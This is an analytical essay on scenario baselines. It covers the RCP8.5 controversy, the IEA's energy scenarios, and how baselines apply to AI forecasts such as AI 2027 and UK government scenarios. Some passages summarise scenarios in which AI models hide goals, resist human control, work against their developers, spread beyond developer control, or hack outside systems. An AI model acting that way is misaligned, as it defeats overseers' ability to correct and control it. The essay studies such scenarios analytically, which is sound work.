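On 16 May 2026 Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on his social network, Truth Social. He claimed that the "United Nations TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections, RCP8.5, were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Three days later McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) replied in *Factcheck*, published by the climate news site Carbon Brief. They took the committee to be the IPCC.

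The projections weren't the IPCC's own, and it had not admitted anything. It convened the 2007 meeting that led to the RCPs, but research teams built them. The 2026 scenarios came from ScenarioMIP, which works under the World Climate Research Programme, a different UN body. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the ScenarioMIP team treated the IPCC's input like any other review comment. In a statement on 20 May, the IPCC said it owned neither the new scenarios nor those in its previous assessment. So it had not retired any scenarios, and it will assess the new set alongside many others.

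No one had admitted that the projections were wrong, either. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged that emissions would not rise as high as in SSP5-8.5. The projections are estimates of how much the planet would warm if emissions did rise that high, and the paper gave no reason to doubt those estimates.

Van Vuuren and colleagues opened their draft to public discussion on 30 January 2025, almost four months before Trump's executive order. The New York Post still claimed that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and The Australian wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped" alarming forecasts.

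On RealClimate, Schmidt called it "bad faith" to present the change as an admission, and described the new set of pathways as a routine update that researchers had planned for years. Each set has to join onto recorded emissions, and the year where they join moved from 2014 in CMIP's sixth round to 2023 in the seventh. That explains why there is a new set, but not why its highest pathway is so much lower, since earlier updates had left the top roughly where it was.

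### From planned revision to supposed confession

The false attribution to the IPCC predates Trump's post. Pielke announced on 29 April that RCP8.5 was "officially dead", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5*. He believes the president's post "surely" originated with his blog, but adds that Trump "didn't get everything right". On 5 May the trade news service Carbon Pulse, citing other media, ran the headline *UN climate panel scraps extreme scenarios* (2026). Even the Philadelphia Inquirer's article, a Washington Post report that disputed Trump's conclusions, described the IPCC as "poised to retire" the scenario.

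The journalists' mistake was partly understandable, because most people had met RCP8.5 in IPCC reports. The idea that someone had admitted an error came more from the old label. Readers who had seen RCP8.5 called "business as usual" for a decade thought of it as a forecast, and forecasters usually drop a forecast because it has failed. Van Vuuren and colleagues could have anticipated this, but they didn't mention in their sentence on SSP5-8.5 that many researchers had misused it.

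The timetable made matters worse. ScenarioMIP barred people from publishing analyses of the final scenario data before 1 September, even on social media, so scientists who defended the change in May had to rely on placeholder figures. The previous scenarios started in 2015, so a single revision reflected a decade of cheaper solar power and new policy. If the scenarios had been updated annually, as Schmidt wants, the top of the range might have come down in steps too small to make the news.

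### Progress or an old mistake

Many scientists attribute the lowering of the highest pathway to climate progress. Chris Smith, one of the paper's authors, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, by another author, King (2026), also credits climate action. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) attributes the change to "successful climate mitigation efforts". Nine of the ten climate scientists the Associated Press (2026) interviewed said that the scenario had been unlikely but plausible when it first came out. Ten is a small sample, and climate scientists aren't necessarily experts on coal.

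Pielke replies in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that the scenario was impossible from the start, because it needed too much coal, a large industry turning coal into liquid fuel, and a slowdown in the long decline of solar costs. He compares it to a projection of his son's height. His son grew a foot between the ages of 12 and 16 and at that rate would have been nine feet tall at 28, but he stopped at six foot two, and not because his parents paid attention to his diet. Liebreich agrees with Pielke and calls the suggestion that the scenario had only recently become implausible a "fig-leaf".

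Pielke is right that a scenario's plausibility depends on the evidence available when it is made. In 2011 some of that evidence pointed towards high emissions. World coal use had grown by nearly 50% in a decade, and the tenfold rise in coal use in RCP8.5 requires only about 26% a decade. But that growth has to continue for ten decades, and estimates of recoverable coal had been falling since the 1990s. RCP8.5 was therefore already a poor guide to the energy system in 2011. We can't say whether its likelihood was negligible, because nobody has set a threshold for that.

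His point about solar power is less secure. He argues that falling costs continued a fifty-year trend and so can't be credited to policy. In a post that Skeptical Science republished, Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster answer that governments helped create the trend, through American research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment. Anyone who extrapolates the trend assumes that such support will continue.

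The three also estimate the progress from policy and technology together without starting from RCP8.5. Warming by 2100 is about 3.5 °C in the average no-policy scenario in the database for the IPCC's sixth assessment, and 2.8 °C in the preliminary version of Medium. The difference, 0.7 °C, is their estimate, whereas starting from RCP8.5 would give 1.7 °C. With Medium's final figure of 2.9 °C, the estimate falls to 0.6 °C. It may be too low, because some of the no-policy scenarios already included cheaper clean energy. Climate Action Tracker, which follows governments' policies, lowered its warming projection from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026.

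Progress therefore explains between 0.6 and 1 °C of the gap between RCP8.5 and Medium. The rest is warming that was never likely, and people who credit climate policy with the whole gap are repeating the "business as usual" mistake.

### Doubts about High and the years after 2100

Pielke had expected the High scenario to repeat the old assumption about coal. After seeing the final data in September, he accepted the scenario's coal use as extreme but plausible. In High, the world uses 1.5 times as much coal in 2100 as in 2025, and coal supplies 27% of its energy, about the same share as now.

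He still doubts High's path after 2050. In that scenario, carbon emitted per unit of energy falls by 0.4% a year, its average rate since 1900, until 2050 and then almost stops falling. It ends the century at 0.471 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year, whereas his extension of the trend gives 0.370. He considers this implausible on its face and points out that the scenario's makers released no formal analysis of plausibility. They should have, but his comparison depends on the starting year. By his own figures, carbon per unit of energy fell from 0.554 in 1990 to 0.516 in 2024, or about 0.2% a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.44 in 2100, and High would be only 7% higher.

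Pielke also objects to how people present the results. On 22 September Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* about a new round of "forecasts". They put the odds of reaching 3 °C under today's policies at about 50% by 2100 and 75% by 2150, and the odds of passing 4 °C by 2150 at 25%. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) replied that these were projections that depend on a scenario, and that the emissions after 2100 did not come from policy modelling.

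He is right on both counts. The 25% is the chance of passing 4 °C if emissions follow Medium and its extension to 2150, and it reflects uncertainty about how the climate would respond. If there were a 50% chance of emissions following that path, and governments otherwise cut them enough to rule out 4 °C, the overall chance of passing 4 °C would be 12.5%. Integrated assessment models supplied the emissions only up to 2100, and Van Vuuren and colleagues extended them with simple rules. They checked the extensions against physical limits, such as fossil fuel reserves, but checked their social and economic plausibility less thoroughly.

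Pielke goes too far when he calls the use of the extensions a "Trojan Horse" for RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling groups to run every scenario to at least 2150. The planet will keep warming for as long as carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero, so a projection that stops in 2100 leaves out the later warming.

Hausfather's case for taking high warming seriously doesn't depend on the extensions. In preliminary calculations, warming under High in 2100 ranged from 2.5 to 4.4 °C, depending on how sensitive the climate is and how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers, notes that warming could exceed 4 °C by 2100. An engineer can therefore test a sea wall against 4 °C of warming using the upper part of High's range, without assuming anything about emissions after 2100.

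## The dispute over the International Energy Agency's scenarios

Critics of RCP8.5 often cited the International Energy Agency's (IEA) energy scenarios as a more realistic guide to emissions, but those scenarios have also been disputed. Campaigners accused the agency of making continued fossil fuel use look inevitable, and American Republicans later accused it of making the decline of fossil fuels look inevitable. Both groups wanted to change which scenarios the agency publishes and which one readers treat as the default.

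### The agency and its outlook

Industrialised countries founded the agency in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis, to coordinate their response to oil supply disruptions. It is based in Paris and has 32 member countries. Under Fatih Birol, its executive director since 2015, it has broadened its work to include renewable energy and climate goals.

Member governments set the IEA's budget every two years and supply much of the money. IENE's *US To West's Energy Watchdog* (2026), a Reuters report, puts American dues at about $6 million a year, roughly a quarter of a total budget of $22 million. But the IEA gives its operational budget for 2024 as €77.9 million. The smaller figure probably covers only members' required dues, since the agency also receives voluntary contributions, which paid for about a third of its spending in 2017. American dues are only about 7% of the larger budget, so losing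 them would hurt the agency less than the usual figure of a quarter suggests.

The agency's main publication is the annual *World Energy Outlook*, which covers every fuel and region and includes detailed data tables. Governments and companies base energy policies on the agency's analysis, according to Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030*. Investors also use the scenarios to test whether an oil company's plans would still make money if demand fell. Oil companies and OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, also publish outlooks, but they have a financial interest in oil sales.

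### The rule behind each scenario

The dispute has involved four scenarios. Three are exploratory, meaning that the modellers choose policy assumptions and project the results. The fourth, Net Zero, is normative, because the modellers start from a goal and work out what would achieve it.

| Scenario | Rule | Editions of the outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Include only policies that governments have already enacted or brought into force | 2010 to 2019, and since 2025 |
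| New Policies, renamed Stated Policies in 2019 | Add policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force | since 2010 |
| Announced Pledges | Assume that governments meet all their announced targets in full and on time | 2021 to 2024 |
| Net Zero by 2050 | Bring carbon dioxide emissions from energy to net zero by 2050 | since 2021 |

Suppose a country has a fuel-efficiency law that runs to 2030, a detailed draft of a stricter law, and a pledge to sell only electric cars from 2040. Current Policies includes the existing law. Stated Policies adds the draft if the agency thinks the government will carry it out, and Announced Pledges adds the pledge. Net Zero may require electric cars sooner than any of the other scenarios.

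Stated Policies therefore depends on the agency's judgement of which plans are serious. Current Policies requires less judgement about governments, but it still needs assumptions about technology. According to RiEnergia, Current Policies makes cautious assumptions about how quickly new energy technology spreads, whereas Stated Policies assumes faster adoption. In the 2025 version of Current Policies, according to the IEA's *Expanding the world we know*, electric vehicle sales stall in regions without strong policy support. The difference between the two scenarios therefore does not isolate what the additional policies would achieve, much as the difference between two RCPs did not isolate the effect of climate policy.

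### How the names and the line-up changed

Until 2009 the outlook had a "Reference Scenario", which assumed that governments would keep existing policies and add none. In 2010 the agency renamed it Current Policies and made a new scenario, New Policies, the central one. A third scenario showed how the world could meet a climate goal. From 2017 this was Sustainable Development, which also aimed for cleaner air and access to energy for everyone.

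The name New Policies could mislead readers into thinking that the agency was guessing what governments would do next. In its 2019 outlook, the agency renamed the scenario Stated Policies to make clear that it included only measures governments had already announced.

The agency dropped its Current Policies scenario from the 2020 outlook, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, because it found a return to business as usual hard to imagine. In May 2021 it published its first full Net Zero scenario in a separate report. The British government had requested the report for the COP26 climate talks, which it was about to host. That autumn's outlook made Net Zero central and added Announced Pledges, and the agency soon dropped its Sustainable Development scenario.

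Current Policies returned in the 2025 outlook. The agency said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic was over, Argus Media reports in *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). The same edition dropped Announced Pledges because too few countries had submitted new commitments to give a meaningful picture, according to Inspectioneering's *IEA world oil and gas demand could grow until 2050* (2025). That explanation was reasonable in 2025, when new pledges under the Paris Agreement were due, but Announced Pledges did not return to the main set of scenarios in 2026.

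These changes moved Stated Policies to the middle of the range without changing its contents much. In 2024 it had the highest emissions of the three main scenarios, and oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three. In 2025 it was between Current Policies and Net Zero. The new set therefore has the kind of tempting middle scenario that the organisers of the RCPs had tried to avoid.

### Oil and gas in 2050

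In the 2025 version of Current Policies, world oil demand rises from about 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. Under Stated Policies it peaks at 102 million around 2030, Vietnam Star reports, and then declines. The two scenarios differ by more than 11 million barrels a day in 2050, which would sell for about $280 billion a year at an assumed price of $70 a barrel. For an investor considering a new oil field, the choice of scenario would determine whether the market appears to be growing or shrinking.

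In the Current Policies scenario, natural gas demand reaches 5,600 billion cubic metres in 2050, about a third above its 2024 level. In Stated Policies, it grows into the 2030s and then levels off.

OPEC expects oil demand of 123 million barrels a day by mid-century, which is higher than even the Current Policies scenario. Current Policies falls between OPEC's forecast and Stated Policies, but that doesn't make it the most likely of the three, because OPEC's members have an interest in high demand.

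The 2026 outlook includes an Additional Response Case, in which governments respond to the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, by speeding up electrification and efficiency. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, another Reuters report, gives oil demand in 2035 as 97 million barrels a day in this case and just over 101 million under Stated Policies. That difference of 4.4 million is close to the gap of about 4 million between the latest Stated Policies figure and the previous year's Current Policies figure. The choice between the agency's two main policy rules therefore changes projected oil demand in 2035 about as much as a strong response to what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history.

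### Pressure to put climate goals at the centre

Campaigners objected that governments and companies treated New Policies as the expected future, although it led to far more warming than the Paris Agreement allows. A company could cite the scenario to justify a new oil field, and if enough companies did so, their investments would help bring about the demand it projected. In April 2019 a group of investors, scientists and business figures wrote an open letter asking Birol to produce a scenario that limited warming to 1.5 °C and make it central to the outlook.

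The agency maintained that its scenarios were not forecasts and that Sustainable Development was already consistent with the Paris Agreement. The first reply was correct but didn't fully answer the complaint, because the agency had called New Policies its central scenario. The second depended on how to read the agreement, which aims to hold warming well below 2 °C while pursuing efforts to stay within 1.5 °C. The agency had designed Sustainable Development to keep warming well below 2 °C, but the campaigners wanted a scenario that met the 1.5 °C limit.

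Analysts also criticised the agency's record on solar power. Its reports repeatedly projected that annual installations would level off, but they kept rising. A scenario that excludes future policies will miss any growth those policies cause, so the errors didn't prove bias. But investors who used the central scenario as a forecast would have underestimated solar power year after year.

The 2021 Net Zero report gave campaigners most of what they wanted. It concluded that a world on the Net Zero pathway needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Many people dropped the condition and repeated this as advice to stop investing at once. If demand follows the Current Policies scenario instead, the world will need a great deal of new supply.

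### Pressure from the United States

Republican lawmakers made the opposite complaint. In March 2024 Senator John Barrasso and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Birol that the agency was undermining energy security by discouraging investment in oil, gas and coal. Donald Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, a former gas executive, had called the agency's projections of a peak in oil demand "nonsensical", and in July 2025 he threatened to withdraw the United States from the agency unless it reformed. House Republicans backed a spending bill that would have cut off American funding for it.

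Four months later Current Policies returned, and critics welcomed it. The National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, called the scenario a "more realistic baseline" in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* (NCEA, 2026). OPEC described the new outlook as a "rendezvous with reality". The Institute for Energy Research, an American free-market group, wrongly blamed Announced Pledges for the agency's projection that oil demand would peak before 2030. Demand had also peaked before 2030 under Stated Policies, which does not assume that governments keep their pledges.

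The administration's request that energy analysts produce a scenario with more fossil fuel was compatible with its earlier attack on climate scientists for using RCP8.5, an emissions pathway it considered too high. Warming is about 2.9 °C under the Current Policies scenario, compared with nearly 5 °C under RCP8.5.

Wright was still not satisfied when energy ministers met in Paris in February 2026. He called the agency a "climate advocacy organization" and said it should stop publishing the Net Zero scenario, according to SEJ's *U.S. Tells International Energy Agency to Drop Its Focus on Climate Change*. He gave the agency about a year to abandon its net-zero agenda. AFP's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026) reports his view that the world has a "0.0 percent chance" of reaching net zero.

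A normative scenario shows what meeting a goal would require, so a low chance of success is a poor reason to drop it. Governments can use it to judge whether the goal is worth the cost, or whether they have waited too long to meet it. Wright's objection is stronger against anyone who values an oil company as if Net Zero were the expected future.

Sophie Hermans, the Dutch deputy prime minister, chaired the meeting and told AFP that the agency's task was to provide governments "with all scenarios". Birol said the agency would "continue to have multiple scenarios", but declined to comment on the demand to remove Net Zero. In September Wright repeated the threat to leave. He wanted the agency to focus on its core mission rather than on "scenarios that are more politically popular", according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026).

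The agency published its next outlook on 19 November 2026 and kept the Net Zero scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, reports that the main scenarios had changed little in a year. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) puts their warming at 2.5 °C to 2.9 °C under stated or current policies. It also quotes Birol's standard reply to critics, that the agency offers several scenarios, "none of which are forecasts". Wright's deadline expires in early 2027, and Birol's term ends that year.

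### Evidence of influence

American influence is easiest to see in the documents that ministers issue. In 2024 they named the climate crisis and the phasing out of fossil fuels as the agency's top priority. *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities* (Giordano, 2026) points out that the priorities listed in February 2026 did not include climate change. For the first time since 2017, the meeting ended without a joint communiqué. People with knowledge of the matter told EnergyNow (2026) that leading members could not reconcile their views. The chair issued her own summary, which recorded that a "large majority" of ministers still considered the shift to cleaner energy important for limiting climate change.

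The evidence about Current Policies is weaker. The scenario returned a few months after Wright's first threat, and he later praised Birol for restoring it. In an interview republished by BusinessDay, Birol denied that American pressure was the reason and cited growing political, economic and energy uncertainty. Wright benefits from taking credit and Birol from denying American influence, so neither account is strong evidence. No public document shows that the agency revived the scenario at Washington's request. The agency also had a sound analytical reason to revive it, because governments were weakening climate policies in 2025 and a current-policy baseline shows what happens if their remaining plans fail.

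Some changes that look like concessions follow from the agency's own rules. S&P Global notes that the 2025 version of Stated Policies projected oil demand in 2035 to be 1.3 million barrels a day higher than the previous year's version had. Congress had voted that summer to end tax credits for electric vehicles. A scenario built on government policy should show more oil use after a large country repeals such credits, whether or not anyone has threatened the agency.

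The clearest evidence of influence from the climate side is that the British government, which had an interest in the subject, requested the Net Zero report, as the agency openly acknowledged. But requesting a study is different from dictating its results, and by 2021 many governments had set net-zero targets and needed to know what these involved. For the 2019 letter, as for the return of Current Policies, the only evidence of influence is the timing. The agency renamed its central scenario seven months after the letter and published Net Zero two years after it.

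The Net Zero scenario is the best test of how much a large funder can influence the agency's scenarios. Wright publicly asked the agency to remove it, set a deadline and threatened to leave, and the agency kept it. Most other members supported the energy transition, so dropping the scenario would have angered them. An agency that depends on many governments with opposing interests has some protection from each of them, which an AI scenario project with one main funder would lack. The protection is weaker when a funder wants a scenario added, because the agency can agree without taking anything away from the other members.

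### Order and names

The agency did not rank the 2025 scenarios by likelihood, but Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* notes that Current Policies came before Stated Policies in both the chapters and the data tables. Dourian found that Current Policies also drew the most comment. The order may have contributed, but journalists would probably have led with that scenario anyway, because it had been absent for five years and contradicted the previous edition's message about peak oil.

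How the agency uses a scenario may matter more than where it appears in the outlook. The 2024 outlook tested the effect of uncertain factors by varying them within Stated Policies, and the 2026 outlook compares its Additional Response Case with the same scenario. Stated Policies therefore still serves as a baseline, although the agency says it has no preferred future.

The names can confuse even specialists. An interviewer at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy had thought of one scenario as the reference case, the closest approximation to where the world is heading, and asked how to understand the outlook now that it had two. "Current policies" and "stated policies" sound almost alike, and neither name indicates that the scenarios also differ in how fast technology spreads. "Current policies" may also sound more realistic than it is, since governments rarely go 25 years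 without adopting a new energy policy.

The IEA's net zero scenario has kept its name, but its warming path has changed. In 2021, Net Zero by 2050 described a route to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. In the 2026 outlook, warming reaches 1.7 °C and stays above 1.5 °C for decades before returning to that level by 2100. The change reflects years of continued emissions, but anyone who compares Net Zero figures from the two editions is comparing different climate outcomes.

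Readers also have no fixed rule for judging changes to the set of scenarios. If the agency had stated in advance when it would add or drop a scenario, readers could check whether it followed that rule when it removed Current Policies in 2020 and restored it in 2025. Instead, the agency gives a separate explanation with each edition, and critics on either side can attribute the change to pressure from the other.

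## Baselines in AI scenarios

Each of the IEA's energy scenarios follows a written rule about which policies to count. AI scenarios often lack such a rule, so when a scenario ends badly, readers can't tell whether the people in it tried and failed to prevent the harm or never tried. The rule is also harder to write for AI. Governments make most climate policy, but much AI safety work happens inside the companies that build the models, and they can start or stop it without a change in the law.

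### Four meanings of "no intervention"

Someone who asks what AI will do "if nobody intervenes" could have any of four baselines in mind.

- A no-policy baseline removes all efforts to make AI safe, including laws already in force and the companies' own safety work.
- A current-policy baseline keeps the rules in force on a stated date and adds none.
- A commitments baseline assumes that governments and companies do everything they have promised, as the IEA's Announced Pledges scenario did for climate targets.
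- A trend baseline extends measured trends, such as growth in computing capacity or test scores, and makes no explicit assumption about policy.

The no-policy baseline is hard to define for AI. An energy modeller can set the carbon price to zero and change nothing else. But companies train chatbots to follow instructions both for safety and because customers want it, so removing the safety effort would also change the product. Safeguards added to a finished model are easier to separate. For example, comparing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos could show what Fable's stronger safeguards prevent.

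The trend baseline includes implicit assumptions about policy. AI developed over the past few years under chip export controls, safety testing and public pressure, so anyone who extends the trend assumes that these influences will stay about as strong as they were.

### Laws and promises at the end of 2026

A baseline that assumes no AI policy is already inaccurate, because two US states have passed laws regulating AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to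 $1 million for a first violation.

In early December 2026, a baseline limited to laws in force would include SB 53 but not the RAISE Act. The IEA's Current Policies rule, which also counts laws enacted but not yet in force, would include both. The cut-off date matters too, because a baseline fixed at the end of May 2026 would have missed the executive order on AI oversight that President Trump signed on 2 June. He signed it less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

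On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact under which each company is to have four layers of checks, some carried out by outside evaluators and by board members independent of management. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It therefore belongs in a commitments baseline, where someone still has to decide how much it will change.

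Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No law required the delay, so a baseline built only from legislation would omit it. The omission may not matter much for a scenario set in 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

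Nobody has measured how much these steps together reduce risk. The two state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, and the accord's auditors have barely begun work. Outcomes may still be close to those of a no-policy baseline, but a scenario writer would have to show that.

A no-policy AI scenario also leaves out the reaction to accidents, much as climate scenarios leave out the damage from warming. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far. If modest failures can bring six rival companies to the White House, a scenario in which no government reacts to far worse ones needs an explanation.

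### One rule measured against four baselines

Suppose a government wants to know how much a new rule would reduce the chance of a serious AI incident by the end of 2030. The rule would require every developer of powerful models to pass an outside audit before release. The government first has to define "serious". Basu mentions a report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, so under a loose definition the incident has already happened. In this example, "serious" means at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

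The numbers below are invented. If the chance of an incident in any one year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one incident in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If the yearly chance of an incident, p, is 12%, for example, the chance of four years without one is 0.88⁴, or 60%, so the chance of at least one incident is 40%. We assume that compulsory audits halve the yearly chance wherever companies don't already have audits.

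| Baseline | Yearly chance without the rule | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance with the rule | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 20% | 59% | 34% | 25 points |
| Current policy | 12% | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| Commitments kept | 6% | 22% | 19% | 3 points |
| Trends continued | 8%, rising by half each year | 52% | 29% | 23 points |

The rule's benefit is small against the commitments baseline because the accord's signatories have already hired auditors in that baseline. The rule extends audits only to non-signatories, which cuts the yearly chance from 6% to 5%. In the trend baseline, the yearly chance rises from 8% to 27% as models become more capable, so most of the benefit comes in the last two years.

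If an incident would cost $100 billion on average, the rule is worth about $25 billion against the no-policy baseline and about $3 billion against the commitments baseline. If the rule cost $10 billion, it would be worth more than it cost against every baseline of the four except the commitments baseline. Lobbyists on either side could therefore choose the baseline that suited them without falsifying any numbers.

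The current-policy baseline is usually the right choice for deciding on a new law, because it shows what the law would add to companies' existing obligations. The no-policy baseline is useful for measuring how much all efforts so far have achieved. The commitments baseline is useful for testing whether a law would be redundant, but the result depends on whether companies keep their commitments. If there were a 50% chance that they would, and otherwise only current policy applied, the expected benefit of the law would be about 11 points.

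### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) contains five scenarios that "do not account for any policy intervention from the UK government", so that departments can test their plans against them.

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Slow Burn has little disruption, while in Open Frontier freely downloadable models nearly match the best ones and criminals widely use them. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Workers mostly keep their jobs in Augmented Growth, but unemployment reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and has hidden goals that lead it to resist human control.

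The rule covers only one government. In Augmented Growth, for example, allied countries agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, and the US government uses various powers to influence the leading AI companies. Including these policies makes sense for British planners, who can't set American policy and have to prepare for whatever it turns out to be. But an American official couldn't use the set as a no-policy baseline, because it already includes American policy.

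The scenarios don't fully keep to the rule for Britain either. In Augmented Growth, the allies that set the standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that Britain belongs to. That scenario also includes transformed public services with better healthcare, and the state runs most of Britain's healthcare. In Transformation Economy, planning constraints, which are existing British policy, limit the supply of computing power. The set is closer to a current-policy baseline with some helpful government decisions added. A department that used Augmented Growth to test whether Britain should join international standards would find little benefit, because Britain has already joined them in that scenario.

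The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and says repeatedly that they are not predictions. It is less careful in its key findings, where it says that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete to develop the most advanced AI, so a reader could fairly conclude that this scenario is one of the less likely ones.

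Readers who want a default will probably choose one of the two middle scenarios, because the current rate of progress continues in both. The foreword also expresses the hope that the set will serve as a "shared baseline" across government, meaning a common starting point for planning. But five scenarios with very different levels of unemployment can't be a single baseline to measure a policy against.

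### The two endings of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) call their scenario in *AI 2027* a "best guess" and say that their goal is "predictive accuracy". The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over most AI research during 2027. That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that the newest model is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story then splits into a race ending, in which OpenBrain continues despite the evidence, and a slowdown ending, in which it returns to a less capable model.

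None of the four baselines fits the main story. It includes plenty of government action, such as tighter chip export controls and a joint oversight committee, all of which Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected. The story is "business as usual" in the sense that it describes the future they thought most likely. They intended it to be read as a forecast, not as a description of a world without intervention.

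The two endings share the same history up to October 2027, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of one decision, as comparing two climate scenarios built on the same SSP isolates the effect of policy, because the endings were written by different methods. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so it is closer to the IEA's Net Zero scenario, which also starts from a desired result. The gap between the endings shows how much is at stake, but not how much a slowdown would help, because the slowdown was written to succeed.

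MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, published the essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* on its website. The essay praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path, and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". A reader who accepts this would treat the race as the default and the slowdown as barely plausible, which is a much gloomier message than presenting the two endings side by side suggests.

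Even as a forecast, the scenario is easy to misread. AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been the team's modal year for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI with general human-level ability, and that the team's medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027.

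The AI 2027 team had been open about this from the start. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, asks whether they really think things will move this fast and answers "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the team kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". *Thoughts on AI 2027* says that almost nobody connected with the scenario expected events to move as fast as it depicted. A LessWrong commenter replied that they didn't expect this either, and gave a median for AGI in the second half of 2028. Most people who had heard only the title could not have known this. They would have taken the year as a prediction, just as people took RCP8.5 as a prediction because it was labeled "business as usual".

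### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and says that it is not predicting a single outcome. The scenarios differ in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is, though the paper acknowledges that neither dimension is precisely defined. Each scenario has its own list of "baseline assumptions", which are premises rather than a baseline for measuring policy.

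In The Plateau, developers run out of good training data, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest. In Big AI, agents become highly capable but still need human oversight, a handful of American companies dominate, and access to computing power determines who leads. Big AI also assumes growing restrictions on freely downloadable models, so anyone who used it to test a new restriction on such models would be adding the policy to a world that already has part of it.

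The Plateau has two endings, which depend on whether one enormous training run succeeds. If it disappoints, AI becomes a cheap and useful everyday tool. If it works, powerful agents soon spread beyond their developers' control, and a wave of hacking leads the United States, the European Union and China to ban the open publication of large models. As with the White House accord, the policy response comes after the harm. The endings differ because of technology, so readers can use them to ask what preparations would help in both, but not to estimate the effect of a policy.

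The set has no declared default and is less likely than *AI 2027* to be mistaken for a forecast. But in mid-2025 a cautious reader might well have taken The Plateau as the sensible assumption, since it comes first and needs no breakthroughs. Its account of the next 18 months has proved badly wrong. It has capabilities levelling off and funding becoming scarce by late 2026, but the best score on Epoch AI's index reached a record that November, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its premise of slow adoption has proved more accurate.

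### Forecasts that expected too little

The extreme climate scenario RCP8.5 became a problem because researchers called it the expected future without checking whether it was. Researchers could make the same mistake with an extreme AI scenario such as *AI 2027*, but they could make it just as easily with a slow one, and perhaps more easily, because a slow scenario sounds prudent.

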